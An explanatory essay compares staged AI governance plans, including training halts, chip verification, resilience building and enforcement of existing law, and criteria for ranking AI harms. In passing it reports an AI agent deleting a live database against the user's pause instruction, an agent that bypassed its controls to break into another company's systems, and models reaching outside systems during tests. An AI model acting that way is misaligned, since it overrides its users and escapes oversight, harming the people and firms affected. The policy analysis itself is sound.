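# Which AI governance measures should come first when people disagree about the harms

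## Why the order of measures matters

AI governance steers how people build and use artificial intelligence through laws, technical standards, company policies and agreements between states. Plans for it usually come in stages, with some measures taking effect at once and others waiting for a date, a test result or the creation of an agency. Deciding what comes first is hard because people who work on AI disagree about which of its harms is most pressing. Some would begin with the fraud and discrimination that already hurt people, others with irreversible disasters that have not happened yet. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review of the field, describes policy priorities as resting on "some view of the problem and of the options", so people who disagree about the problem will also tend to disagree about the order of measures.

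### The basic terms

A *measure* is anything a government, company or international body does to reduce harm from AI. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a typical one, a requirement since 2 August 2026 that organisations label any deepfakes (images, video or audio that AI has generated or altered) they publish. A *harm* is damage to people, their rights or property, or institutions they depend on. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes a small case from July 2025, in which an AI agent (a program that plans and carries out tasks with little human help) deleted a company's live database after the user had told it to pause all changes.

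A *staged plan* divides measures into steps and states a reason or condition for moving from one step to the next. The European Union's AI Act works this way. Duties for companies that make general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to investigate and fine those companies a year later (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). *Lead time* is the time between deciding on a measure and having it in force. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, so the power to fine had a lead time of about two years.

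*Severity* is how bad a harm would be if it happened, counting its reach, its duration and whether anyone could reverse it. A pandemic that began with an AI-designed pathogen would be severe on all three counts, although none has occurred. *Urgency* is how much is lost by acting later. It depends on whether the harm is already occurring, how fast it spreads and how much time remains to intervene. Fraud with cloned voices is urgent because a criminal with one working script can use it on thousands of people. Both sets of factors come from the World Internet Conference, which uses them for rough comparisons and sets no numerical thresholds.

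*Tractability* is how much a given effort can reduce a harm. After the agent deleted the database, the coding platform separated its customers' test databases from their live ones, a modest change that guards against the same accident. Misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is much less tractable. IISD, a policy institute, notes in its summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that such misuse is harder to prevent and trace.

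### Why everything cannot come first

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* database lists 2,206 proposed measures that researchers extracted from 47 published frameworks, about half of them from 2025. It doesn't record which measures anyone uses or how well they work. Many entries must overlap, but even a tenth of them would be more than existing agencies could handle.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models, has 145 staff across six teams. Soares counted 34 people in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, but hiring them depends on the EU's 2027 budget. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*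 Chloé Touzet, who leads policy at the non-profit SaferAI, told Soares that the Office should therefore concentrate its people on the few companies with the most capable models. That would leave less staff time for the many smaller firms whose products also affect people.

Testing capacity is even scarcer. ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that the US government's centre for assessing new AI systems receives 10 million dollars a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and that in November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. A centre of that size cannot test every new model for every danger, so choosing which tests to run means ranking the harms, even if only implicitly.

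Political attention follows events. The Next Web reported that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that within days two members of the US Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. The act would require developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down. Slower harms seldom get such quick attention. Legislatures also have a fixed number of sitting days, and EU lawmakers spent part of 2026 renegotiating dates in a law they had passed two years earlier.

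Some of this scarcity is a choice, because Congress could easily afford to multiply a 10-million-dollar budget. But trained examiners and agreed test methods take longer to obtain than money, and a larger budget would not settle which measures to start with.

### What order changes

Some measures cannot work until others are in place. The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, rely on technical standards that tell a company how to comply and on bodies that can check whether it has. When the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone those rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, it tied the delay to when the standards and checking bodies would be ready, as Lawfare explained. Bans also depend on other measures, and the Commission acknowledges that enforcement requires member states to name and fund national authorities.

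Early rules also shape later ones. The AI Act does not require chatbots to disclose that they are AI where this is "obvious" to the user. Desara Dushi, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that this test derives from the "average consumer" of EU consumer protection law, a notion she considers vague. Early enforcement may also shape later enforcement. Touzet expects the first three to six months of enforcement "to set the tone for years", although her organisation was campaigning for early action at the time, so the forecast is partly advocacy.

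The order of measures also matters because some harms are irreversible. A company can restore a deleted database if it has a backup, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once strangers have copied it, or bring back people who have died. A measure introduced after such a harm cannot undo it. The measures themselves call for the same caution, because their effects can also last. A licensing scheme that drives small firms out of a market may still affect that market long after the worry behind the scheme has faded.

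### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a technology policy researcher, gave the timing problem its standard form in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, which Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Early in a technology's life, when society can still control it, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow", because people have built businesses, habits and infrastructure around the technology.

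AI is moving quickly from the early condition to the late one. In OECD countries, a group of mostly rich democracies, the share of firms using AI rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) links the dilemma to what legal scholars call the pacing problem, which is that legal institutions are structurally unable to keep up with technical change. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) makes the stronger claim that by the time harms become visible, institutional inertia "may render meaningful correction impossible". History only partly supports this. Governments did take lead out of petrol, but it took decades, and people breathed in the lead in the meantime.

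Collingridge did not think the dilemma insurmountable, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out. He advised planners to stop relying on forecasts and to prefer decisions that are cheap to correct. He called the cost of remedying a mistaken decision its *control cost*. Where planners cannot know that cost in advance, he favoured options with low fixed costs, so that a mistake wastes little. He also wanted societies to keep several technical options open and to choose technologies whose errors are discovered quickly. He found the opposite qualities in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks and the US space shuttle: large units, heavy capital spending, specialised infrastructure and long construction times.

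Frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, does well on some items in this list and badly on others. Its data centres are large and expensive, and it depends on a few suppliers of chips and cloud services. But a company that runs a model on its own servers can change or withdraw it within hours, far faster than anyone could alter or demolish a tower block. This makes some AI decisions easy to correct, as long as the model stays on those servers and customers can manage without it.

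Collingridge's dilemma does not settle which measures should come first. Someone worried about present harms can argue that there is no excuse for delay, because the evidence is in and entrenchment is under way. Someone worried about catastrophe can answer that equally good evidence of a catastrophe would arrive only once it had happened. Genus and Stirling also point out that Collingridge never explained how to determine who counts as affected by a technology, or how to give those people influence over decisions. A staged plan needs to address both questions, since the people it affects have to live with its order for years.

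### Risk and uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. He used *risk* to mean "a quantity susceptible of measurement". For example, an insurer does not know which houses will burn this year but knows roughly how many, so it can set its prices. *Uncertainty* is what cannot be measured in this way. Knight thought the two so different that a measurable uncertainty "is not in effect an uncertainty at all".

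*How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, a December 2026 OECD blog post by Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé, writing in their own names, applies the distinction to AI, using cyberattacks as an example. Tests can show that a model helps with certain hacking tasks, but not how many more attacks an economy will suffer or how much worse those attacks will be.

The usual way to compare harms is to multiply the probability of each by its severity. A hypothetical harm that would kill a million people has an expected toll of 1,000 deaths a year if its annual probability is one in 1,000, but only one death a year if the probability is one in a million. A planner comparing it with a harm that reliably kills 50 people a year would put the catastrophe first on the higher estimate and second on the lower, and there is no record of past cases to help her choose between the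 estimates. Many decision theorists argue that a careful person can put a probability on anything, if only by asking what bet she would accept, but that number would express her own judgement, and other careful people would choose different ones.

Familiar harms are also less well measured than they look. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards logged about 2,700 in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025 and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. The entries are media reports that software collects and sorts. The World Internet Conference warns that changes in press coverage and collection methods affect the totals, so the rise does not measure how fast the harms are growing.

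### The harms in dispute

Fraud, deception and discrimination involving AI have already occurred. Since April 2025 the FBI has recorded campaigns in which criminals use AI-generated voices to pose as senior US officials and try to obtain accounts, sensitive information or money. Before Ireland's 2025 presidential election, a deepfake video falsely showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax office's self-learning risk model had used nationality as an indicator when selecting childcare-benefit claims for checks. The World Internet Conference's report contains little on discrimination, so its list of pressing harms may be incomplete.

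Job loss and concentrated power are harder to place in the order. The Bank of Korea found that employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, and that 268,000 of those jobs were in industries with high exposure to AI. Employment among people in their fifties rose in the same industries. The Bank could not separate the effect of AI from other changes in hiring, so the cause of the losses is unproven. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, found in 2025 that a small number of suppliers dominate the markets for the chips, cloud services and pretrained models behind generative AI. This market concentration is different from the outcome that worries people most, in which a small group uses AI to escape elections, courts and the need for other people's cooperation. That outcome had not happened by December 2026.

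The harms that could be catastrophic, meaning on the scale of a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses, fall under weapons and loss of control. Armed forces already use AI to help choose targets, a subject that the World Internet Conference leaves out. An international group of experts warned in April 2026 that AI is lowering the expertise needed to misuse biology, but no mass-casualty attack with an AI-designed pathogen is known. Loss of control has occurred on a small scale. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face had bypassed its controls, and in three incidents at Anthropic, another AI developer, badly configured tests let models reach outside systems. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that "there were a number of concerns that were only theoretical until this year." An AI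 system that people can never stop is still a forecast, and people disagree about whether the small cases are early steps towards it or ordinary security failures.

Anyone writing the first stage of a plan has to answer three questions. The first is how to rank harms as different as a stolen pension and an engineered plague, when even a study that polled 272 experts in repeated rounds has to start from their judgements. The second is how to turn that ranking into an order of measures, given that the worst harm may have the slowest remedy. The third is what happens to that order when people whose cooperation it needs reject the ranking.

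## How existing plans decide what comes first

Few published plans rank the harms of AI and use that ranking to order their measures. Planners usually start with the harm they fear most and a guess about when it will arrive, and those two beliefs largely determine the first stage. Some would begin with a worldwide halt to the development of more capable AI, others with inspections of data centres, stronger defences against misuse, or stricter enforcement of labour and competition law.

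### Halting development first

*A Narrow Path* (2024), by the London campaign group ControlAI, is an early staged plan for preventing human extinction by superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every intellectual task. In Phase 0, Safety, countries would immediately set up laws and institutions to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for the next 20 years. They would ban AI systems that improve other AI systems or can break out of the computers they run on, and would limit how generally capable any system may become. Phase 1, Stability, adds international institutions to keep rival states or a rogue developer from undoing the bans. Phase 2, Flourishing, begins once countries have blocked superintelligence and the international system is stable. Scientists would then learn to measure intelligence properly and to build powerful AI that stays under human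 control.

ControlAI puts the bans first because, it says, nobody can control an entity more intelligent than humans, and nobody can predict how intelligent an advanced AI will turn out to be. If both claims are true, a developer cannot approach the dangerous level carefully and stop just short of it.

Phase 0 would be expensive and unpopular. It would stop some of the world's most valuable companies from pursuing their main ambition for two decades, to prevent something that has never happened. ControlAI defends it by assuming that the extinction risk is real and asking what would remove it. By that standard, a cheaper and more popular plan that leaves the risk in place fails. The group adds that people can still have what they hope for from AI, such as an end to disease and extreme poverty, as long as they remain in control of it. This is a good argument for anyone who grants the assumption,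 but it gives someone who thinks the risk is one in 10,000 little reason to accept a 20-year delay.

The plan may have a bigger problem than its cost. Apart Research's *Moratorium on the development of general AI systems* (2025), an entry in a contest to find weaknesses in the plan, pointed out that countries have little incentive to join the treaty system in Phase 0. A government that doesn't share ControlAI's fear would be giving up a valuable technology for nothing, and both later phases depend on such governments joining.

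Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), fear the same harm but put the halt fourth of six stages in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their proposed agreement would ban training a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, somewhat less than developers used for several leading open models in 2025. Training runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations would need approval and monitoring. The agreement would also restrict research that makes AI more capable, and owners of more than a handful of AI chips would have to keep them in monitored buildings.

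The stages lead up to this slowly:

1. The United States and China declare that neither will be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets. They begin tracking chips and start research on how to verify a halt.
2. They set up secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems, and warn each other before large training runs.
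3. They negotiate the halt and test the verification methods on each other.
4. The agreement takes effect and the halt begins.
5. Researchers use the time to work on alignment (making an AI's goals match what people want), and governments prepare for unemployment, misuse and concentrated power.
6. The world builds superintelligence, using what it learned in the fifth stage.

Scher and colleagues call this sequence a "hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation". They include it because neither government was willing to accept a halt in 2025, but both might accept declarations and chip registers. Arms control has often begun this way. The order is also practical, because nobody can verify a limit on training without knowing where the chips are. The harm they fear most therefore determines the goal of the sequence, but the first steps depend on what governments will accept and what later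 measures require.

They set no date or test for moving from one early stage to the next, and expect governments to take bigger steps as political will grows. They are more specific about when the halt could end, and suggest conditions such as a field of alignment research with years of success behind it, an established consensus that its methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single, globally monitored project to build the next systems. Even these conditions leave a lot to judgement, because someone has to decide what counts as success.

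One part of the proposal does base its order on numbers. When the agreement takes effect, countries must find and register their clusters of chips, and the largest clusters have the earliest deadlines. Cluster size is measured in H100s, Nvidia AI chips counted here as performing roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second each.

| Size of cluster, in H100-equivalents | Time it needs to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Deadline for registering it |
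|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 11.7 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Each deadline falls at about the time a hidden cluster of that size could finish a forbidden training run. Large clusters are also the easiest to find, since they use a lot of electricity and show up in satellite images. Ranking clusters by urgency therefore gives the same order as ranking them by ease of detection, so deciding what comes first is unusually easy here.

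In announcing the proposal, MIRI stresses that nobody knows "when we might pass a point of no return", which is a reason not to wait until the danger is clearer. Scher and colleagues add that delay makes a measure harder to enforce. They use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. After five years at that rate, a developer would need only 1/243 of the original amount, and inspectors would have to watch correspondingly smaller clusters. Eventually they would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong as well as impractical. The estimate describes a past average, and they warn that a single invention could bring two years' worth of progress at once.

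### Slowing down and then resuming

*AI 2040* (2026), better known as Plan A, is a story by the AI Futures Project, an American non-profit, about a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls the story a recommendation rather than a prediction. Its director, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, told Lawfare that the story simply assumes the government does what the authors recommend.

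In the chronology Hamamoto (2026) gives in *What Is AI 2040?*, Congress passes an AI Transparency Act in 2027 that changes little, and AI becomes the biggest issue in the 2028 election. In 2029 the United States proposes a deal and China accepts. Owners of large data centres and makers of chips declare what they have bought and sold, each country sends inspectors to the other, and all new training stops while existing models keep running. By the end of the year each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its AI computing power.

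In 2030 the signatories restart research and monitor one another's work. AI systems then become more capable in controlled steps, and the economy grows by about 50% in 2032. As jobs disappear, the US government starts paying every adult a dividend funded by fees on computing power and robots. In 2035 AI matches the best human experts in every field, and the signatories pause again. They spend the next five years on alignment, with vast numbers of these expert-level systems doing much of the research, and in 2040 they cautiously resume work toward superintelligence.

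Progress through the first part of the plan depends on verification, because research cannot restart until each side trusts its count of the other's chips. After 2035, progress depends on alignment. Kokotajlo says the second pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, so the story's 2040 date is not a deadline.

Kokotajlo explains the harms behind this order most clearly in his interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). He fears loss of control most, followed by concentration of power, a third world war, mass unemployment and misuse by small groups. He considers most such misuse manageable, except for biological weapons. He puts slowing down first because he thinks it helps with nearly all of these harms. He told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that delay "gives society more time to prepare".

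The plan has three more principles. Developers would publish how they train their models, so that outsiders could spot dangerous methods or hidden loyalties. Companies in many countries would be allowed to catch up, so that no single firm or government held all the power. Kokotajlo added the last principle, reversibility, to fix a problem that the others create. Computing power would keep accumulating during the deal, so if the deal collapsed, a new race would go faster than the old one. The plan therefore puts new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could have them destroyed without attacking the owner's territory.

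Scher and colleagues would keep the halt for decades if necessary, but others with much the same fear want to resume after a year. Scott Alexander gives three reasons in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Treaties fall apart, as the New START agreement on nuclear weapons did when it expired in 2026. A country that had hidden 1.5% of its chips could use them to build something dangerous in somewhat more than a decade. And better chips and algorithms will eventually let small laboratories train models that now require a city-sized data centre. Alexander, who helped write the scenario but isn't listed as an author, concludes that the signatories should get what they want from the deal within a decade or two.

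The authors acknowledge how much depends on this forecast. In a passage quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040* (2026), they advise readers to prefer a full shutdown if they expect the deal to be stable and doubt that more capable AI would help with safety research. But the authors expect that even a well-run shutdown "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so". Their disagreement with MIRI is therefore mostly about how long a treaty between two rival powers can last and whether expert-level AI can be trusted to do useful safety work.

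The probabilities given for these plans are all personal judgements. Eli Lifland, a co-author, gives Plan A a 72% chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI if governments attempt it from 2029, compared with 50% for a plan that physically sabotages China's programme and 25% for an all-out race. According to Hamamoto, Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact figures but is confident that Plan A is better. Five co-authors put the chance that Plan A will happen at all between 3% and 15%, and the chance of a race between 25% and 50%. The summary of Rodriguez's interview gives Plan A a 5% to 20% chance of happening.

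Kokotajlo has since changed his mind about the first step. He told Rodriguez that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same, because Chinese developers build largely on American progress and would slow down too. His interim suggestions include requiring companies to reserve 80% of their computing power for customers, leaving 20% for research. He changed his view of what is achievable but not his ranking of the harms, so a belief about which harm is worst narrows the choice of first measure but does not determine it.

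### Building resilience first

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, arrive at almost the opposite order of priorities in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed nearly everything, but over decades and with people in charge throughout. They don't deny that AI will become much more capable, but they argue that capability is only the start of a long process, because companies then have to turn new methods into products, and people and organisations have to learn to use them.

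The last step is usually the slowest. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for decades, until they rebuilt their factories around them. A program widely used in hospitals to predict sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed about two-thirds of cases in practice. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such failures, together with safety rules and professional caution, to keep AI out of the most dangerous roles until people understand it better.

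Narayanan and Kapoor think the most credible harms arrive gradually and involve people at every point: accidents, deliberate misuse, discrimination, worse working conditions, a weaker press, more inequality and more concentrated power. They treat a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI as speculative, and they reject numerical estimates of its probability as a basis for policy because nobody has a sound way to produce them.

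They therefore prioritise two goals. The first is to reduce uncertainty by funding research on risks, monitoring how people use AI and where it fails, and protecting whistleblowers. The second is resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the user wants it for marketing or fraud, so they would put much of the defence in email filters, browsers and banks, where the attack can be recognised. Resilience also includes strengthening democratic institutions and hiring technical experts into government, which would be useful even if AI developed very differently than they expect.

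Narayanan and Kapoor advise against beginning with limits on who may build or share powerful models. They argue that such limits would concentrate AI in a few companies and leave everyone else unprepared when the technology spread anyway. Their programme implies an order in which governments gather evidence and strengthen defences now, and take drastic steps only if the evidence comes to justify them. It has no dates and no event that would open a second stage, so it isn't strictly a staged plan.

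### Confronting corporate power first

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, starts with harms that are already happening. Its 2025 report *Artificial Power*, by Kate Brennan, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, argues that the central problem is the power AI gives a few large companies over workers, public services and the economy. Employers use AI to watch staff and cut labour costs, and public agencies use it to decide who gets help. *Artificial Power* also argues that promises and warnings about human-level AI both serve the industry by making its growth seem inevitable and drawing attention away from what its products do to people today.

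The report ends with a roadmap that calls for campaigns on issues people already feel in their daily lives, worker organising as a check on how employers introduce AI, and what AI Now calls a zero-trust policy. AI Now had set out that approach in 2023 with two other advocacy groups, Accountable Tech and the Electronic Privacy Information Center. Their framework starts with enforcing existing laws, followed by simple, bright-line bans on unacceptable uses. It would also require companies to prove throughout a product's life that it is not harmful.

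Speed is the main reason for starting with existing law. Consumer protection, anti-discrimination, labour and competition laws already apply to companies that use AI, so a regulator can open a case without waiting for a legislature. A case can also help someone who has lost a job or a benefit to a faulty system. AI Now puts bright-line bans next because it distrusts the companies, and bans leave them less room to interpret the rules in their own favour. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, AI Now sets no trigger (an event fixed in advance that brings the next measure into force). It expects progress to depend on how much power workers and the public can build.

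### What each order costs if its premise is wrong

The first measures in these plans differ about as much as their authors' expectations do.

| Plan | Harm that drives the order | When the authors expect it | First measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Extinction | Unpredictable, so act now | Bans on dangerous kinds of AI |
| Scher and colleagues | Extinction | Possibly within years | Declarations and chip tracking, leading to a halt |
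| AI Futures Project | Loss of control, then concentrated power | Around 2030 without a deal | Counting chips and pausing training |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Accidents, misuse and gradual social damage | Over decades | Gathering evidence and building resilience |
| AI Now Institute | Corporate power over workers and the public | Already happening | Enforcing existing law and organising workers |

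If superintelligence turns out to be remote or easy to control, a halt would have kept useful AI from patients, researchers and poor countries for years. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this loss, and also that a halt would end the American lead in AI and damage industry and financial markets. Alexander adds that AI might help prevent other disasters, such as pandemics and nuclear war, and that the case for delay weakens as those risks build up.

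A long halt could also do political damage. Governments would be tracking researchers and monitoring data centres, and Scher and colleagues admit that an authoritarian government could abuse those powers. They answer that the present course is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. Like the case for the halt itself, that answer assumes superintelligence is coming soon. If it isn't, the alternative to new surveillance powers is merely an under-regulated industry. The early stages of their sequence are much easier to justify, since a hotline between Washington and Beijing or a plan for handling AI emergencies would cost little and might be useful even if superintelligence is far off.

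Adopting Plan A would matter even if the plan rested on a mistake. Alexander disagrees, writing that if AI brings only modest innovations in the 2040s, "none of this really matters one way or the other". Verification equipment would be cheap, at perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre according to the summary of Rodriguez's interview. But governments would also have stopped training worldwide for a year and made companies publish their methods, and a company cannot take back a trade secret once its competitors have read it.

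Plan A could also fail in the opposite direction. A commenter on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* (2026) argues that millions of expert-level AI systems working for years would produce superintelligence long before 2040. If so, the years of controlled growth would cause the harm the plan is meant to prevent. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, accepts a related point and thinks building so many data centres is a good idea only if secret projects are a serious danger and both verification and the agreed destruction of chips work reliably.

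Narayanan and Kapoor's order would do the most harm if a catastrophe came quickly. Scher and colleagues argue that resilience would then be built too late, because some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, are cheap to launch and very hard to defend against. Even if defenders eventually win, AI may for a time be able to attack systems that nobody has yet secured.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that restrictions are fragile too. A single leak or a rival developer can defeat a ban on sharing a dangerous model, and a society that relied on the ban would have no other protection. Attackers also face practical obstacles, while defenders can use the same AI to find and repair weaknesses. Such defence works fairly well for software, where a company can look for flaws before it releases a product, but less well for pathogens, because vaccines and better ventilation take much longer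 to spread than a software update. Kokotajlo thinks most misuse by small groups is manageable, but also makes an exception for pathogens.

Loss of control is even harder for the resilience programme to address, because slow adoption by hospitals and factories offers little protection against something that begins inside an AI company. Kokotajlo complains that developers are automating their own jobs first, when it would be much safer to automate them last. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but much less understanding of how much this would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. These findings are a problem for anyone who counts on decades of warning, but they don't establish the timetable in Plan A.

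AI Now's first measures have a similar gap. Enforcing employment law does nothing to restrain a model in its developer's own data centre, and breaking up large technology companies might increase the number of developers to oversee. But putting catastrophe first also leaves identifiable people worse off. A family wrongly refused a benefit in 2027 gains nothing from a limit on training, and under Plan A, people who lose their jobs receive no dividend until the 2030s.

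Both camps fear concentrated power, which AI Now ranks first and Kokotajlo ranks second. AI Now means the power that employers, cloud companies and government contractors already exercise, while Kokotajlo worries mainly about a future in which a few companies take over most jobs, choose the values of their AI in private and eventually command armies of robots. Someone who shares AI Now's view would therefore start with labour inspections and competition law, and someone who shares Kokotajlo's would start with chip inspections.

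Other authors try to avoid committing to either view in the first stage. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and build their ability to regulate "when and if it becomes clear that regulation is needed". The Institute for Progress also favours preparation, partly because it fears that a public backlash could otherwise lead to badly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centres. Its researchers' *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026) begin by asking companies to publish how far they have automated their own research.

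This approach wastes little if the danger turns out to be small. But it assumes that the need for stronger measures will become clear early enough to put them in force. Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. If he is right, a law with the two-year lead time of the EU's AI Act would have to pass almost immediately to take effect by then.

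## Criteria for ranking harms, and how the ranking changes with them

People can agree on the facts about AI and still disagree about which harm is worst, because "worst" can mean the most likely harm, the one that does the most damage on average, or the one that could do the most damage. An invented example shows how the choice of meaning affects the ranking. Suppose a planner assigns each of three harms a probability over the next ten years and a size in arbitrary units of damage.

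| Harm (invented figures) | Probability | Size | Probability × size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.9 | 100 | 90 |
| Job loss | 0.4 | 300 | 120 |
| Catastrophe | 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 |

Fraud ranks first by likelihood, job loss by expected harm (probability times size), and catastrophe by worst case. Planners who accept every number in the table could therefore still disagree about which harm to address first.

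Planners who agree to rank harms by expected harm can still disagree about the order if they assign the catastrophe different probabilities. At a probability of 0.02, its expected harm is 200 and it ranks first by a wide margin, while at 0.005 its expected harm is 50 and it ranks last. It ranks first above 0.012 and last below 0.009, and nobody can measure the probability of an unprecedented event that finely. Fraud's rank is much less sensitive to errors in its probability, because even if fraud were certain, its expected harm would be only 100, too little to overtake job loss.

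### Likelihood times severity

Engineers and insurers usually multiply probability by severity, but official definitions of risk are looser. The International Organization for Standardization's *Risk management* (ISO 31000, 2018) defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives" and adds that people usually express it in terms of sources, events, consequences and likelihood. *Framing Risk* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls it a "composite measure" of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. The EU's AI Act defines it as a "combination" of probability and severity, in almost the same words as ISO/IEC Guide 51, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes as the root of many international product safety standards.

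None of these definitions requires multiplication. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, treat it as the most straightforward of several readings of "combination". In symbols,

expected harm = Σ P(*E*) × *s*(*E*),

where P(*E*) is the probability of an event *E*, *s*(*E*) is its severity, and the sum covers every harmful event under consideration. The argument for this formula is that a planner who uses it for many separate decisions will keep total damage lowest in the long run. The argument is weaker for something that can happen only once, because a society that has suffered an irreversible disaster may get no long run in which to average it out.

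The result also depends on what counts as an event. Suppose a chatbot has a one-in-a-million chance of seriously harming someone in any single conversation. A company that wants a low rating will prefer to rate the risk per conversation. But with a million conversations a day, the chance of at least one such harm is about 63% each day, and the expected total is about 365 a year. Gasiola and colleagues make the same point about social media, where each post may affect a user's mental health only slightly but the effects add up.

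Harms with no precedent are even harder to rank. Some statisticians would estimate the probability of something that has never happened as zero, while others would start from a prior judgement and get a small positive number. A cautious regulator might use the top of the plausible range, and a company might use the bottom. Gasiola and colleagues call it "risk hacking" to choose a method because it gives a convenient answer, and they warn that a company could keep an estimate at zero by collecting little data. They recommend asking for estimates under several interpretations. This is sensible, but it will often produce several rankings.

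Other industries can compare their risk estimates with set limits. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million broadly acceptable. Frontier AI developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they add safeguards. These thresholds describe what a model can do but don't provide a probability of harm to multiply by severity.

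Many developers also judge a new model by how much risk it adds relative to a baseline, such as their own previous model or a competitor's. Each increase can look small while the total risk keeps growing, so a planner who ranked harms by these increases could repeatedly put a fast-growing danger near the bottom.

Some companies add more factors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a formula that multiplies likelihood, severity and observability to give each hazard a score from 1 to 64. The expanded version includes duration and speed of onset, so a sudden harm scores higher than an otherwise identical gradual one. That makes sense for machine faults, because a sudden fault leaves operators little time to react. Applied to society, the formula would rank job loss and declining public trust lower because they happen gradually.

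### The worst case

A planner who distrusts the probabilities can ignore them and compare only the worst outcome of each harm. In the invented example, catastrophe then comes first whether its probability is 0.02, 0.005 or one in a billion. This keeps the planner from dismissing a disaster because somebody guessed a low probability.

Ranking harms by their worst case also makes the ranking depend on imagination. Fraud has a size of 100 in the table, but someone could describe a wave of cloned voices that sets off a bank run, then a depression, then a war. Almost any harm has a worst case this bad if the story is long enough, and without probabilities there is no reason to end the story at any particular point. In practice, people who reason from the worst case still use probability to decide which stories are worth considering.

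Gasiola and colleagues describe a more usable version they call severity-first, in which the regulator sets a minimum severity and estimates probabilities only for the harms that exceed it. The probability-first version sets a minimum probability and examines severity afterwards. In the invented example, a minimum size of 1,000 means the planner estimates a probability only for the catastrophe, whereas a minimum probability of 0.1 rules the catastrophe out before the planner considers its size.

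Some argue that the AI Act implicitly ranks harms by severity first. The Act bans police from using live facial recognition and similar identification systems in public places, with some exceptions, because the interference with people's rights is so serious, and the ban doesn't depend on how often harm would result. Probability matters later, when a company whose product falls in a listed high-risk area can escape that classification by showing that its particular use poses no significant risk. This severity-first reading is an interpretation, since the Commission has published no method for calculating risk, but it fits the structure of the Act better than multiplying severity by probability does. Multiplication would give a very severe but very unlikely harm a low expected value, and the Act bans some practices regardless of that value.

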